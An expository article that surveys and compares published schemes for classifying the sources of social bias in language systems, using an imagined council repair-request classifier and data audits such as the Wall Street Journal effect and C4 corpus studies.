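# Classifying the sources of social bias in language systems

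## What a source of social bias is and how language systems are built

Natural language processing is the field of computing that deals with human language. Its systems translate, transcribe speech, sort messages, answer questions and write text, but they work better for some people than for others. Speech-to-text systems, for example, make more mistakes with older speakers and with speakers of African American English, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. To repair such a difference, people must first find its source, the point in building or using the system at which the difference enters or grows. Finding the source takes some knowledge of how people build these systems.

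### Two ways to build a language system

The older design is the supervised classifier, which gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. A developer collects texts, and people attach the correct label to each. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 textbook draft, x is a text, y is its correct label and ŷ ("y-hat") is the label that the program predicts. The program also needs the words in numerical form. Developers used to choose the features by hand, such as a count of positive words. Most now let the program learn an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. Training then adjusts the program's internal weights until its predictions are close to the labels. Finally, the developer tests the program on labelled texts outside the training set and deploys it if the score is good enough.

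A worked example in the textbook scores film reviews by adding 2.5 for each positive word and subtracting 5 for each negative word, with smaller adjustments for four other features. One review with three positive words and two negative ones gets a score z of 0.833, which the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts to a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. In a real system, training derives these weights from labelled examples, and social bias can enter through the same process. If the people labelling the reviews tended to mark down reviews written in a particular dialect, words typical of that dialect would get negative weights.

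A generative language model instead uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. How it picks can matter a good deal. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. A program that draws at random according to those probabilities will write "she" about four times in ten, while one that always picks the most likely token will never write it.

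The probabilities come from training in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in very large amounts of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but follows instructions badly. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request instead of an explanation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model preferred, and often on problems whose answers a program can check. When someone uses the system, the model continues from a prompt,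 which usually combines the user's message with instructions from the company that the user does not see.

The amount of training data and the order of the training stages vary between developers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the full development of six open models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in "mid-training", a further round of next-word prediction on more carefully chosen text. Its developers then trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, merged them into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. They also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text by machine. This adds another possible source of bias, since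 a model may pick up the habits of an earlier model as well as those of human writers.

Both designs can do some of the same tasks. Jurafsky and Martin explain that one can classify a review with a generative model by writing "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". A company that once paid people to label reviews can now use such a model instead. It then inherits whatever the model learned from other people's texts and ratings, which the company usually cannot inspect. In both designs, the sequence of steps from collecting text to using the finished system is called the pipeline.

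### A disputed word

"Bias" once meant a slant. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word's entry into English to the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting of the balls. Statisticians adopted the word for the gap between an estimate and the true value, and in writing about computers it also came to mean unfair treatment. The older senses are still used. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) sorts 6,520 articles by topic and finds a split between technical and social conceptions of bias. Some researchers introduce bias on purpose, as a statistical setting to tune.

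Authors seldom say which sense they mean. Of the 189 papers on social bias in AI that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 155 gave no working definition. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, had found much the same in 146 papers on language systems. They argued that calling a system's behaviour biased implies that something is wrong with it, so a paper should explain what harm the behaviour does, to whom, and why it counts as harm. In 32% of the papers they found no apparent moral concern, often only a concern about the system's performance.

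In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that bias is always a departure from some standard. A law or a benchmark can supply that standard when a program makes decisions about people, they say, but nothing supplies one when a person asks a chatbot for a story. They would rather ask what position a model's output reflects. They are right that no standard comes with the model, but someone can still provide one. A publisher who orders a thousand stories for a school reader can decide how often the doctors in them should be women, then check the stories against that figure. The objection is strongest where nobody is willing to make that decision.

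From here on, social bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats, serves or portrays social groups, judged against a stated ideal.

### Symptom, harm and source

People use "bias" to mean a pattern in a system's output, the harm the pattern does, or its cause. For example, a voice assistant might mishear Black users more often than white users. The extra errors are the symptom, which a tester can count. The harm is the effect on the people who have to repeat themselves. The source might be a shortage of Black speakers in the training recordings, but the error count alone can't establish that.

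Harm takes several forms. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish four:

- Quality-of-service harm: a system works better for some groups than for others. Some language technologies perform worse for Black users, who must put in extra effort to make them work.
- Representational harm: a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. Language models, for instance, routinely misgender transgender and non-binary people.
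- Allocative harm: a system withholds an opportunity or resource. Content moderation software penalises posts in African American English disproportionately, which can keep their writers from taking full part in online life.
- Experiential harm: a system affects how people think and feel. In an experiment by Wenzel and colleagues with voice assistants that made more errors for Black users, Black participants showed more self-consciousness and lower self-esteem than white participants.

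A single fault can cause several of these harms at once, and researchers who measure the symptom may miss the harm that prompted their study. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 papers gave unfair allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers who studied stereotyped word associations often cited unfair résumé screening as the eventual danger but did not measure any screening.

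### Putting numbers on the symptom

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, offer two formulas for the symptom. They designed them for supervised classifiers, though both carry over in part to generated text. An outcome disparity exists when

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Here Y is the true or intended outcome, and Ŷ is the outcome the model predicts. A is a human attribute such as age or gender, and the vertical bar means "given". Q is the distribution the model produces, P is the ideal distribution, and ≁ means "is dissimilar to". In the full formula, each variable also has a subscript D for the domain, which is either the source data or the target population the system will serve.

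Suppose a text generator writes 1,000 short stories about a doctor and uses "he" in 800 of them. In the formula, the attribute belongs to a person and the model predicts something about that person. Here gender appears in the output, so it is natural to compare how often the model uses each pronoun for doctors with how often it ought to. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the gap as twice the difference between the logarithm of the ideal probability and that of the model's probability. For "she", with an ideal probability of 0.5 and a model probability of 0.2, that is 2(ln 0.5 − ln 0.2), or about 1.83. A positive value means that the word is too rare, and zero means a perfect match. The table applies the same calculation to three invented uses of the generator.

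| Use of the stories | Ideal share of "he" | Actual share | Gap | Measure for "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers brochure for pupils | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.83 |
| Portrait of a profession that is 60% male | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.39 |
| Novel set in a period when 80% of doctors were men | 80% | 80% | none | 0 |

The generator is the same in every row, so the verdict depends on the second column, and statistics cannot determine what belongs there. Census figures could show how many doctors are men, but whether a brochure should match those figures depends on its purpose and what its readers deserve. Shah and colleagues admit that people may not agree on an ideal distribution, and that the present state of a profession may not be what most would choose. In that case, they suggest, it may help to settle for a direction of change, such as moving the pronouns for computer scientists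 closer to an even split.

An error disparity concerns mistakes. With the error defined as ε = |Y − Ŷ|, the distance between the true value and the prediction, it exists when

Q(ε | Aᵢ) ≁ Q(ε | Aⱼ)

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are two values of the attribute, for example two age groups. Imagine a tagger, a program that marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Nobody can subtract a verb from a noun, so each word simply counts as 0 if the tag is right and 1 if it is wrong. The tagger gets 5% of words wrong in texts by people under 35 and 8% in texts by people over 60. In 1,000 words from each group that makes 50 errors against 80, or 1.6 times as many for the older writers. The sample has to be large enough to bear the conclusion. With only 100 words from each group the whole difference would come down to three words, which chance could easily produce.

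The ideal is less open to dispute here because Shah and colleagues define it as equal error for every group, but how the tagger is used still matters. If an archive runs the tagger only on letters by people over 60, no gap between the two age groups can arise, although an 8% error rate may still be poor service. Shah and colleagues take this point from Swinton, who wrote about educational tests in 1981 that "the same instrument may be biased in one application, but unbiased in another".

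A generated story about an invented doctor has no correct pronoun, so there are no pronoun errors to count. The same is true of much generated text, so the assessor has to rely on outcome disparity and defend the ideal with which outcomes are compared.

### The same symptom from two sources

Neither formula identifies a cause. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) opens with two imagined cases that show why this matters. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague has built a model that predicts from résumés who would make a good laboratory technician. It learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it rates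 far fewer women than men as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but this does not change the result.

A better sample fixed the problem in the heart-attack case because the sample was at fault. In the hiring case, the ratings were at fault, and every added résumé came with the same kind of rating. Suppose raters approve 80% of qualified men but only 60% of equally qualified women. The model learns from that 60% approval rate whether it sees 100 such women or 10,000. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. Testing might not expose the problem either, because the model can look equally accurate for both sexes if the tester treats the same ratings as the correct answers.

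Suresh and Guttag also warn that even the successful repair, collecting more data, depends on the labels being sound. The medical researcher used records of whether and when each patient had suffered a heart attack. If doctors at her hospital had often missed heart attacks in women, the extra records would have contained the same errors, and her remedy would have failed for the same reason as her colleague's.

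## Choosing among the classifications of bias sources

In the heart-attack and hiring cases, the reader learns at once where the fault lies, but someone investigating a real system has only the symptom and needs a list of places to look. Researchers have published many such lists since 1996. The lists overlap a good deal, but some leave out sources of bias that arise once people use the system, and several use the same name for different faults.

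An imagined case makes the classifications easier to compare. A city council trains a classifier to sort residents' repair requests into urgent and routine. Many people in one district write in a local dialect, and the classifier labels too many of their urgent requests as routine.

### From three categories to five

Ghosh and Wilson credit Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems. Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A crash that loses some residents' requests at random may be unfair to them, but it is not systematic. A rule that ranks burst pipes above broken benches is systematic, but few people would call it unfair.

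Their scheme has three categories. Pre-existing bias comes from society. For example, council staff may have neglected the dialect district for years, and the program then learns from their decisions. Technical bias comes from how developers build the system. If the program reads only the first fifty words of a message, it will miss the problem more often in a district where people usually begin with a long greeting. Emergent bias arises in use, for example when the council starts feeding in transcripts of phone calls although the developers had planned only for emails. The categories are easy to apply, but "technical" covers so many causes that an investigator who settles on it still has most of the work of finding the specific cause left to do.

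The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also uses three categories in its Special Publication 1270 (2022). Systemic bias comes from institutions and their history, statistical and computational bias from data and algorithms, and human bias from the way people think and decide. These categories describe causes rather than stages, so human bias, for instance, can enter when someone picks the training text, labels it or reads the result.

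Shah and colleagues looked more closely at how a supervised classifier is built and found four possible origins of bias in that process. In their formulas, P is again the ideal distribution, A is a human attribute, and Q is any distribution that actually occurs in the data or in the predictions. The subscript s marks the source data, and t marks the target population.

- **Selection bias**: Q(A<sub>s</sub>) ≁ P(A<sub>t</sub>). The people behind the training text differ from the people the system will serve. Dialect writers might make up 25% of the council's residents but have written only 5% of the training requests.
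- **Label bias**: Q(Y<sub>s</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>) ≁ P(Y<sub>s</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>). The labels depart from the ideal in a way that depends on the social group. Suppose 30% of requests from every district deserve the label "urgent". If staff gave it to 30% of requests in the standard language and 20% of those in dialect, the labels are at fault.
- **Overamplification**: Q(Ŷ<sub>s</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>) ≁ Q(Y<sub>s</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>) ∼ P(Y<sub>t</sub> | A<sub>t</sub>), where ∼ means "is similar to". The labels match the ideal, but the model exaggerates a difference in them. Perhaps the city centre has older pipes, so that 30% of its requests are truly urgent against 24% in the dialect district. A model that marks 33% and 15% as urgent has turned a gap of 6 points into one of 18.
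- **Semantic bias**: stereotyped associations held in a model's internal representation of words. If the embeddings place dialect words close to words for joking, the classifier starts with a poor reading of the requests before it has seen a single label.

Semantic bias has no inequality of its own. Shah and colleagues attribute it to the parameters of the embedding model and explain that the population here consists of words in their contexts. A text collection written equally by men and women could still mention far more male doctors than female ones. A separate category is also practical because developers often download embeddings that others have trained, without the training text, so the embeddings are the earliest place they can look for stereotypes that originated in someone else's pipeline.

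Selection bias and label bias can occur separately or together, since one concerns who is in the data and the other whether their labels are right. Shah and colleagues cross the two:

| | Incorrect labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrepresentative sample** | Selection bias and label bias | Selection bias |
| **Representative sample** | Label bias | No bias |

To find its cell, the council can compare the writers of the training requests with the city's population and ask people who know the dialect to relabel a few hundred requests. "No bias" in the last cell is an overstatement, because by Shah and colleagues' definition, overamplification can occur even when the sample and the labels are both sound.

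They also warn that correcting one bias can introduce another. A developer might balance a text collection by age without noticing that one age group has an unusual share of positive labels, and the model then learns to use age as a shortcut. No one can know in advance which attributes to check, either. Age and gender are obvious candidates, but Shah and colleagues imagine that handedness might one day matter.

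Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, keep these four origins and add research design, meaning the choice of questions, languages and methods. Most researchers work on English, which produces more English data and tools and makes English easier for the next researcher to study. This may be why the council's supplier built its product for the standard language. Bias from research design is hard to locate because no single data set or program contains it, and Hovy and Prabhumoye admit that it may become apparent only in hindsight.

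They also widen label bias to include honest disagreement. One linguist may label "social" in "social media" as an adjective and another as part of a compound noun, both for good reasons. Shah and colleagues' formula needs an ideal set of labels, so it cannot be applied to a case like this until someone chooses one of the two analyses.

### Seven sources and a chain of functions

Suresh and Guttag wrote for machine learning in general and list seven sources:

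- **Historical bias**: people sample and record the world accurately, but the world they record is unjust.
- **Representation bias**: the sample contains too little from some part of the population, and the model works less well for that part.
- **Measurement bias**: a recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters, or a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. Label bias is one form of it.
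- **Aggregation bias**: a single model serves groups for whom the same input means different things.
- **Learning bias**: choices in the design or training of the model widen differences in performance.
- **Evaluation bias**: the test data do not represent the people who will use the system.
- **Deployment bias**: harm arises because people use a system differently from how its developers designed and tested it.

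Hovy and Prabhumoye criticise the shorter 2019 version for leaving out modelling, but the learning category in the 2021 version largely addresses this.

Representation bias is broader than selection bias. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways it can arise, one of which can occur even when the sample matches the target population. If 5% of a target population of adults are pregnant, a faithful sample will also contain 5%, and the model will have little data on pregnant people to learn from. Suppose that dialect writers make up 5% of the city and wrote 5% of the 1,000 requests in a training set. Shah and colleagues' inequality does not hold, so there is no selection bias, but the classifier has seen only 50 dialect requests. A council that compares only percentages could approve its data too soon.

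This scheme differs from the others in formally modeling the whole pipeline as a chain of functions. X and Y are what the developer really wants to capture. Here, X is everything relevant about a request and Y is its true urgency.

1. A sampling function s draws a small sample from the target population: s: X<sub>N</sub> → X<sub>n</sub>. N and n are the sizes of the population and the sample.
2. Two measuring functions turn ideas into data. r: X → X′ reduces the situation to the words of a message, and t: Y → Y′ reduces true urgency to a tick that a member of staff put in a box.
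3. Training produces f<sub>actual</sub>: X′ → Y′, which predicts ticks from words. The developer would have liked f<sub>ideal</sub>: X → Y, which predicts urgency from the situation.
4. An evaluation function k computes scores, E, for f<sub>actual</sub> on other measured data, which people may have collected in a different way.
5. A decision function h takes the learned function, a new case x and any outside information z, and yields the real decision d. At the council, h includes the clerk who reads the program's suggestion and knows which repair crews are free.

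The chain helps predict which repairs can work. If the fault lies in t, adding new requests will change nothing because they will pass through the same t, like the extra résumés in the hiring case. The council would have to change how staff judge urgency. If the fault lies in s, the council should collect more dialect requests, since new labels or a new training objective would not fix the problem.

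Historical bias lies in X and Y across the whole population, so a larger sample drawn in the ordinary way reproduces it. Suresh and Guttag think a developer may still be able to counter it by designing the sampling function s to over-sample some cases and under-sample others, which would deliberately make the sample differ from the unjust world it is drawn from.

Aggregation bias calls for a change to f. Suppose that a phrase expresses alarm in the dialect and mild annoyance elsewhere. The developer could let the model learn partly separate rules for the two groups, or transform the data until one rule fits both. Fairness methods that make predictions independent of group membership are popular but would probably fail here, because the phrase's meaning depends on the dialect. To address learning bias, the developer should look at the training objective, and to address evaluation bias, at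 k or the test data. Deployment bias calls for changes around h, such as a display that shows the clerk how uncertain a prediction is.

The same reasoning can be used to check advice from elsewhere. For label bias, Shah and colleagues recommend retraining the labellers or using post-stratification, which means weighting groups to match a population. If the council gives dialect requests more weight, it changes s but leaves the wrong ticks in place. It could instead give more weight to the judgements of staff who know the dialect, which changes t and can help as long as those staff judge differently.

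Suresh and Guttag do not provide a table of remedies because they do not want to suggest that a complete one exists. They also note that their categories are not mutually exclusive. Learning bias can worsen results for a group that is already scarce in the data, so a better sample may reduce a problem that lies partly in the training objective. If the council doubles its dialect requests and the gap closes, the old sample may have been at fault, or the objective may have rewarded overall accuracy, which the group was too small to affect much until its share of the data grew. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence about the source of the bias than it seems.

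A text generator fits the chain less neatly. In pretraining, the next word of the text serves as the label, so no one has to judge anything and t plays almost no role. Human judgement enters mainly in post-training, where a rating serves as a proxy for the quality of a response. An investigator therefore has to go through the chain at least twice, first with writers as the sampled people and then with raters.

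### Schemes made for generative models

Several researchers have since drawn up lists specifically for language models. In *Biases in Large Language Models*, Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023) start from one source, the choice of texts for the training corpus. They then survey biases in generated text by gender, age, sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion and culture. Their survey is useful for identifying kinds of bias, but it offers only one possible source for a bias that someone has already found.

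*Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) lists five factors that contribute to bias: training data, algorithms, labelling and annotation, product design decisions, and policy decisions. The last two are rare in other schemes. Product design decisions include which users and uses to favour. Policy decisions cover the rules a company uses to prevent or encourage certain behaviour in its model.

A policy meant to remove one bias can introduce another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review written for policymakers, reports that Google's Gemini produced pictures of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s. The cause may have been an attempt to ensure racial diversity that did not account for historical requests. An investigator who searched only the training data would not find this source of bias.

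Ferrara's second list, of sources within the model, is less helpful for tracing a bias to its source. It consists of generalisation, propagation, emergence, non-linearity and alignment. Propagation means that a model absorbs and passes on a bias already present in its data. Non-linearity means that a small bias may have large effects in the world, or a large one small effects. Neither is a point at which a bias enters. But alignment, by which Ferrara means training on human feedback, is a stage that an investigator can examine.

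In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) condense earlier schemes, including those of Shah and colleagues and of Suresh and Guttag, into four stages: training data, model, evaluation and deployment. They list harms in a separate table, which helps keep readers from mistaking a stereotype in the output for its own cause. The "model" stage includes how a program selects words when it generates text, and "deployment" includes an interface that changes how people perceive the output. However, they put faulty labels under training data and have no separate entry for post-training.

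The *International AI Safety Report* has the fullest recent list, with nine sources across eight stages. It includes feedback loops, in which a model learns from biased user behaviour and reinforces it. Some entries are doubtful. For example, "label imbalance" appears under model training, but the example given is an image set in which 80% of the images are labelled "male", which is a problem with the composition of the data. Most of the examples concern classifiers and recommendation systems. Post-training has no row here either, although the surrounding text mentions that human feedback can introduce biases depending on who provides it.

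*Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste bias in matchmaking judgements by five language models, uses a much shorter list of three sources: associations learned in pretraining, post-training that shapes how those associations surface, and identity cues in the prompt that activate them. This division suits an assistant well because an investigator can compare a base model with its post-trained version and can remove a cue from a prompt. A cue is a slightly odd kind of source, though, because a surname in a prompt contains no caste stereotype and only triggers an existing one. Some evidence supports separating the two training stages. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which covers more than 780 saved model states, reports that biases emerge very early in pretraining and that post-training largely preserves them.

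Murray-Rust and colleagues, who prefer to speak of a model's "position" rather than its "bias", divide the later stages more finely. They describe layers added by the corpus, the tuning, the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the application and the live conversation. They also separate the position of the people who make a model, the behaviour those people intend and the behaviour the model shows. An investigator who keeps the word "bias" can still use this last distinction to decide whether to look for a fault in how the model was made or, if the model behaves as intended, to question the intention itself. Checking the data won't reveal a problem with the intention.

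Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful biases are an inevitable consequence of how people currently design these models, and that a proper remedy would mean rethinking the assumptions behind the design. Hovy and Prabhumoye give one reason to take this argument seriously, which is that a model trained to predict the most likely next word learns to represent the world as it is rather than as people would like it to be. But even if some bias is inevitable, its size is not fixed, so a developer would still want to find, for example, a filter that doubled a model's bias.

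### The schemes side by side

The table lists each scheme's own category names under the stage where they fit best. A dash means the scheme has no category for that stage.

| Scheme | Before collection | Text | Labels and feedback | Features and learning | Tests | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing | Technical | Technical | Technical | — | Emergent |
| Shah and colleagues | — | Selection | Label | Semantic, overamplification | Selection | — |
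| Hovy and Prabhumoye | Research design | Selection | Label | Semantic, overamplification | Selection | — |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical | Representation | Measurement | Measurement, aggregation, learning | Evaluation | Deployment |
| Ferrara | Training data | Training data | Labelling and annotation | Algorithms | — | Product design, policy |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Training data | Training data | Training data | Model | Evaluation | Deployment |
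| *International AI Safety Report* | Historical | Sampling, selection, label imbalance | Labeller | Feature selection | Benchmark | Contextual, feedback loop |
| *Sima AIunty* | — | Pretraining | Post-training | Pretraining, post-training | — | Prompt cues |
| Murray-Rust and colleagues | Makers' position | Corpus | Tuning | — | — | System prompt, application, conversation |

Three rows have no dashes, but a single entry fills half of the row for Gallegos and colleagues. Neither of the two schemes that deal only with language processing has a category for how a model is used. Hovy and Prabhumoye touch on use under research design, where they mention that researchers may fail to foresee how others could misuse a model.

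A scheme may still catch a fault marked with a dash. Shah and colleagues compare the source data with the target population, so if the council sold its classifier to another city, they would count the change of residents as selection bias. But their formulas could not detect a clerk who stops reading anything in the routine pile, because the residents, labels and predictions would not change. The harm would come entirely from how the clerk used the predictions.

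### Names that clash

Schemes can define the same term differently, so a reader who knows a term from one scheme may misunderstand a finding that uses another. *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (Elsafoury and Abercrombie, 2023) uses "representation bias" for the stereotypes that language models learn during pretraining, and lists "semantic bias" and "intrinsic bias" as synonyms. In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, "representation bias" means that some groups of people are underrepresented in the sample. A developer who assumed the second meaning might recruit more women to write training text and find that the model still associates nursing with women, since writers of both sexes may repeat the stereotype.

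"Selection bias" is used almost as inconsistently. Shah and colleagues apply it to the people behind the data, Navigli and colleagues use "data selection bias" for the choice of texts, and the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for the exclusion of whole kinds of data, such as non-Western languages. Friedman and Nissenbaum call bias "emergent" when it arises while a system is in use, but Ferrara uses "emergence" for unplanned biases that arise inside the model along with unplanned abilities.

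The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" cause similar trouble. Elsafoury and Abercrombie use "extrinsic bias" for a symptom, unfairness in a model's results. Gallegos and colleagues report another usage, in which the term refers to a source of bias, the adaptation of a pretrained model to a particular task. A careful reader will therefore check each paper's definition, or its example if there is no definition, before concluding that two papers have found the same thing.

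From here on, selection bias, label bias, semantic bias and overamplification have the meanings Shah and colleagues gave them, and historical bias and deployment bias have the meanings Suresh and Guttag gave them.

### Causes that come before the pipeline

Most of these categories apply only after someone has decided what to build. Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers consider an even narrower range of sources. Nearly all of the 146 papers they surveyed treated a system's predictions as the potential source of bias, and many also examined data sets, but few considered other decisions about the system.

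One exception was a study by Cao and Daumé of coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. Some programs that do this classify everyone as either a man or a woman. A developer could not fix this by collecting more texts by and about non-binary people, because the task's definition excludes the right answer.

Blodgett and colleagues also found that 16% of the papers stated only vague motives or none, which matters for tracing a bias to its source as well as for ethics. They point out that "racial bias" can mean a bias in what a text expresses about Black people or a bias against Black people as authors. The first might come from stereotypes in the training text and the second from a shortage of Black writers in it. A researcher who has not decided which bias they are studying cannot know where to start looking for its source.

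Besides a clear account of the harm, they want researchers to work with the communities concerned and to draw on what other disciplines know about language and social hierarchy. Sociolinguists, for example, have found that beliefs about which variety of a language is correct often turn into beliefs about the people who speak each variety. Council staff might take a request less seriously because it sounds uneducated, and a supervisor who shares that belief would check their labels and find them correct. Shah and colleagues' table relies on a division between correct and incorrect labels, which is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who make it.

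Elsafoury and Abercrombie look further back, to the social causes of bias. They build on sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of the "New Jim Code", new technology that reproduces old inequities while people take it to be more objective than what came before. They trace each of Hovy and Prabhumoye's five sources to one or more of five social causes: a lack of context, creativity, accountability, diversity and public awareness. Label bias, for instance, comes partly from a lack of accountability. Companies pay labellers so little that they have to rush. The form may offer only two genders, and the labellers have no way to tell its designers that this is wrong. Elsafoury and Abercrombie conclude that the only way to fix bias in language systems is to address the social problems behind it and bring social scientists into the work.

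Their scheme is weak at telling sources apart, because they cite a lack of context for all five pipeline sources and a lack of creativity for four. A cause behind every fault cannot help the council decide whether to relabel its requests or collect new ones. The scheme is better at explaining why the same faults return after each repair.

Defenders of pipeline schemes can reply that developers can act on only some causes. The council's supplier can't undo decades of neglect in one district, but it can change a sample. Suresh and Guttag's account of historical bias supports this reply, since deliberate over-sampling may offset an injustice that the developer can't end. Overamplification supports it more strongly, because by definition it can arise where the labels already match the ideal. A model could therefore exaggerate small differences even in a perfectly just society. Small groups would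 still exist in that society, and models would still have less text from which to learn about them. Social reform therefore can't be the whole remedy, as Shah and colleagues argue against the view that technical countermeasures are merely cosmetic.

Developers can nevertheless change much of what Elsafoury and Abercrombie call social. A company sets its labellers' pay, designs the form they fill in, and chooses whom to hire and which languages to serve. It can also decide not to build or release a system, a decision that Suresh and Guttag themselves hope their framework will inform. A defender who uses the reply to exclude such choices is making an excuse.

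The reply also depends on who the developer is. A council that buys a finished assistant can't change the pretraining text or the city's history, while a legislator can require things of a supplier that no customer could. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) ends by calling for both countering biases in software and remedying their origins in society. That seems right, as long as someone asks in each case who can do which.

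### Matching the scheme to the job

Shah and colleagues' scheme is a good first choice for a classifier that an organisation trained itself. Its formulas show what to count, and the two easiest checks, on the sample and on the labels, can rule out many possible causes of bias in a few days. Suresh and Guttag's chain is better for choosing a repair or judging whether someone else's proposed repair could work.

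Someone planning a new project has no symptom to trace yet, so Hovy and Prabhumoye's category of research design will be more useful, along with Blodgett and colleagues' demand to say who might be harmed and why. The causes Elsafoury and Abercrombie identify are useful to a regulator or funder, who can influence pay, hiring and disclosure across many projects. Friedman and Nissenbaum's three categories are the easiest to explain to a committee.

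An organisation that uses another company's assistant should begin with *Sima AIunty*'s division of bias sources into pretraining, post-training and prompt, and add the product and policy decisions that Ferrara lists as sources. It will seldom see the training data, but it can test the prompts it writes and watch what its staff do with the answers.

Suresh and Guttag's scheme is the best single choice for all these purposes, with two changes. Post-training needs its own entry, because the people who rate a model's responses are rarely the people who wrote its training text. The scheme also needs a step before the first function in the chain, in which the investigator asks who defined the task and which answers that definition rules out.

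## Checking the text a system learns from

An investigator who suspects that the training text is a source of bias should ask who wrote it, what it says about different groups, and what the developers removed before training. Asking in that order saves work. For example, if the collection had hardly any text by a group before filtering, the filter can't be the main reason the group is missing.

### Who wrote the text

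The classic case is the "Wall Street Journal effect". Developers trained many part-of-speech taggers on articles that the newspaper printed in the 1980s and 1990s. Shah and colleagues describe the articles' writers as mostly middle-aged white men, and the taggers work best on writing by people like them. Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard first documented the effect in *Tagging performance correlates with author age* (2015). In both English and German, the taggers made more mistakes on online reviews by people under 35 than on reviews by people over 45. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that such taggers will get worse over time, since much of the world's population is under 30.

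Also in 2015, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard ran a similar test for dialect in *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*. They collected tweets with spellings typical of African American English, such as "brotha", and tweets with the standard spelling of the same words. A professional annotator tagged 100 sentences of each kind by hand, and the researchers judged three taggers against those tags.

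| Tagger | Developed for | Correct tags, African American English | Correct tags, other tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Newspaper text | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 points |
| GATE | Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 points |
| ARK | Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 points |

The newspaper tagger has by far the largest gap, which fits selection bias. But it also got a quarter of the words wrong in the other tweets, so part of its difficulty is with Twitter rather than dialect. The sample is also small. If the sentences averaged 15 words, the gap of 0.4 points is six words in 1,500. Every dialect sentence also contains at least one respelled word by design, and a tagger that got only that word wrong would lose nearly 7 points. The taggers made other errors too, such as getting "finna" (going to) and "witchu" (with you) wrong.

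A language model learns from vastly more text than a tagger, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that this text comes from all kinds of people. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. In an open copy of that collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were large British and American news outlets. Members of racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

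Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages from one crawl in 2019. Just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India and fewer than one in Nigeria, although both countries have many millions of English speakers. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that server location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, because an Indian site may use an American server.

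One can also look for a group's language directly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over 12 open corpora, some of them still used for recent models. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English, excluding one strictly educational corpus used as a baseline. Three native speakers trained in linguistics then read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share could therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed much real dialect, which this check couldn't reveal.

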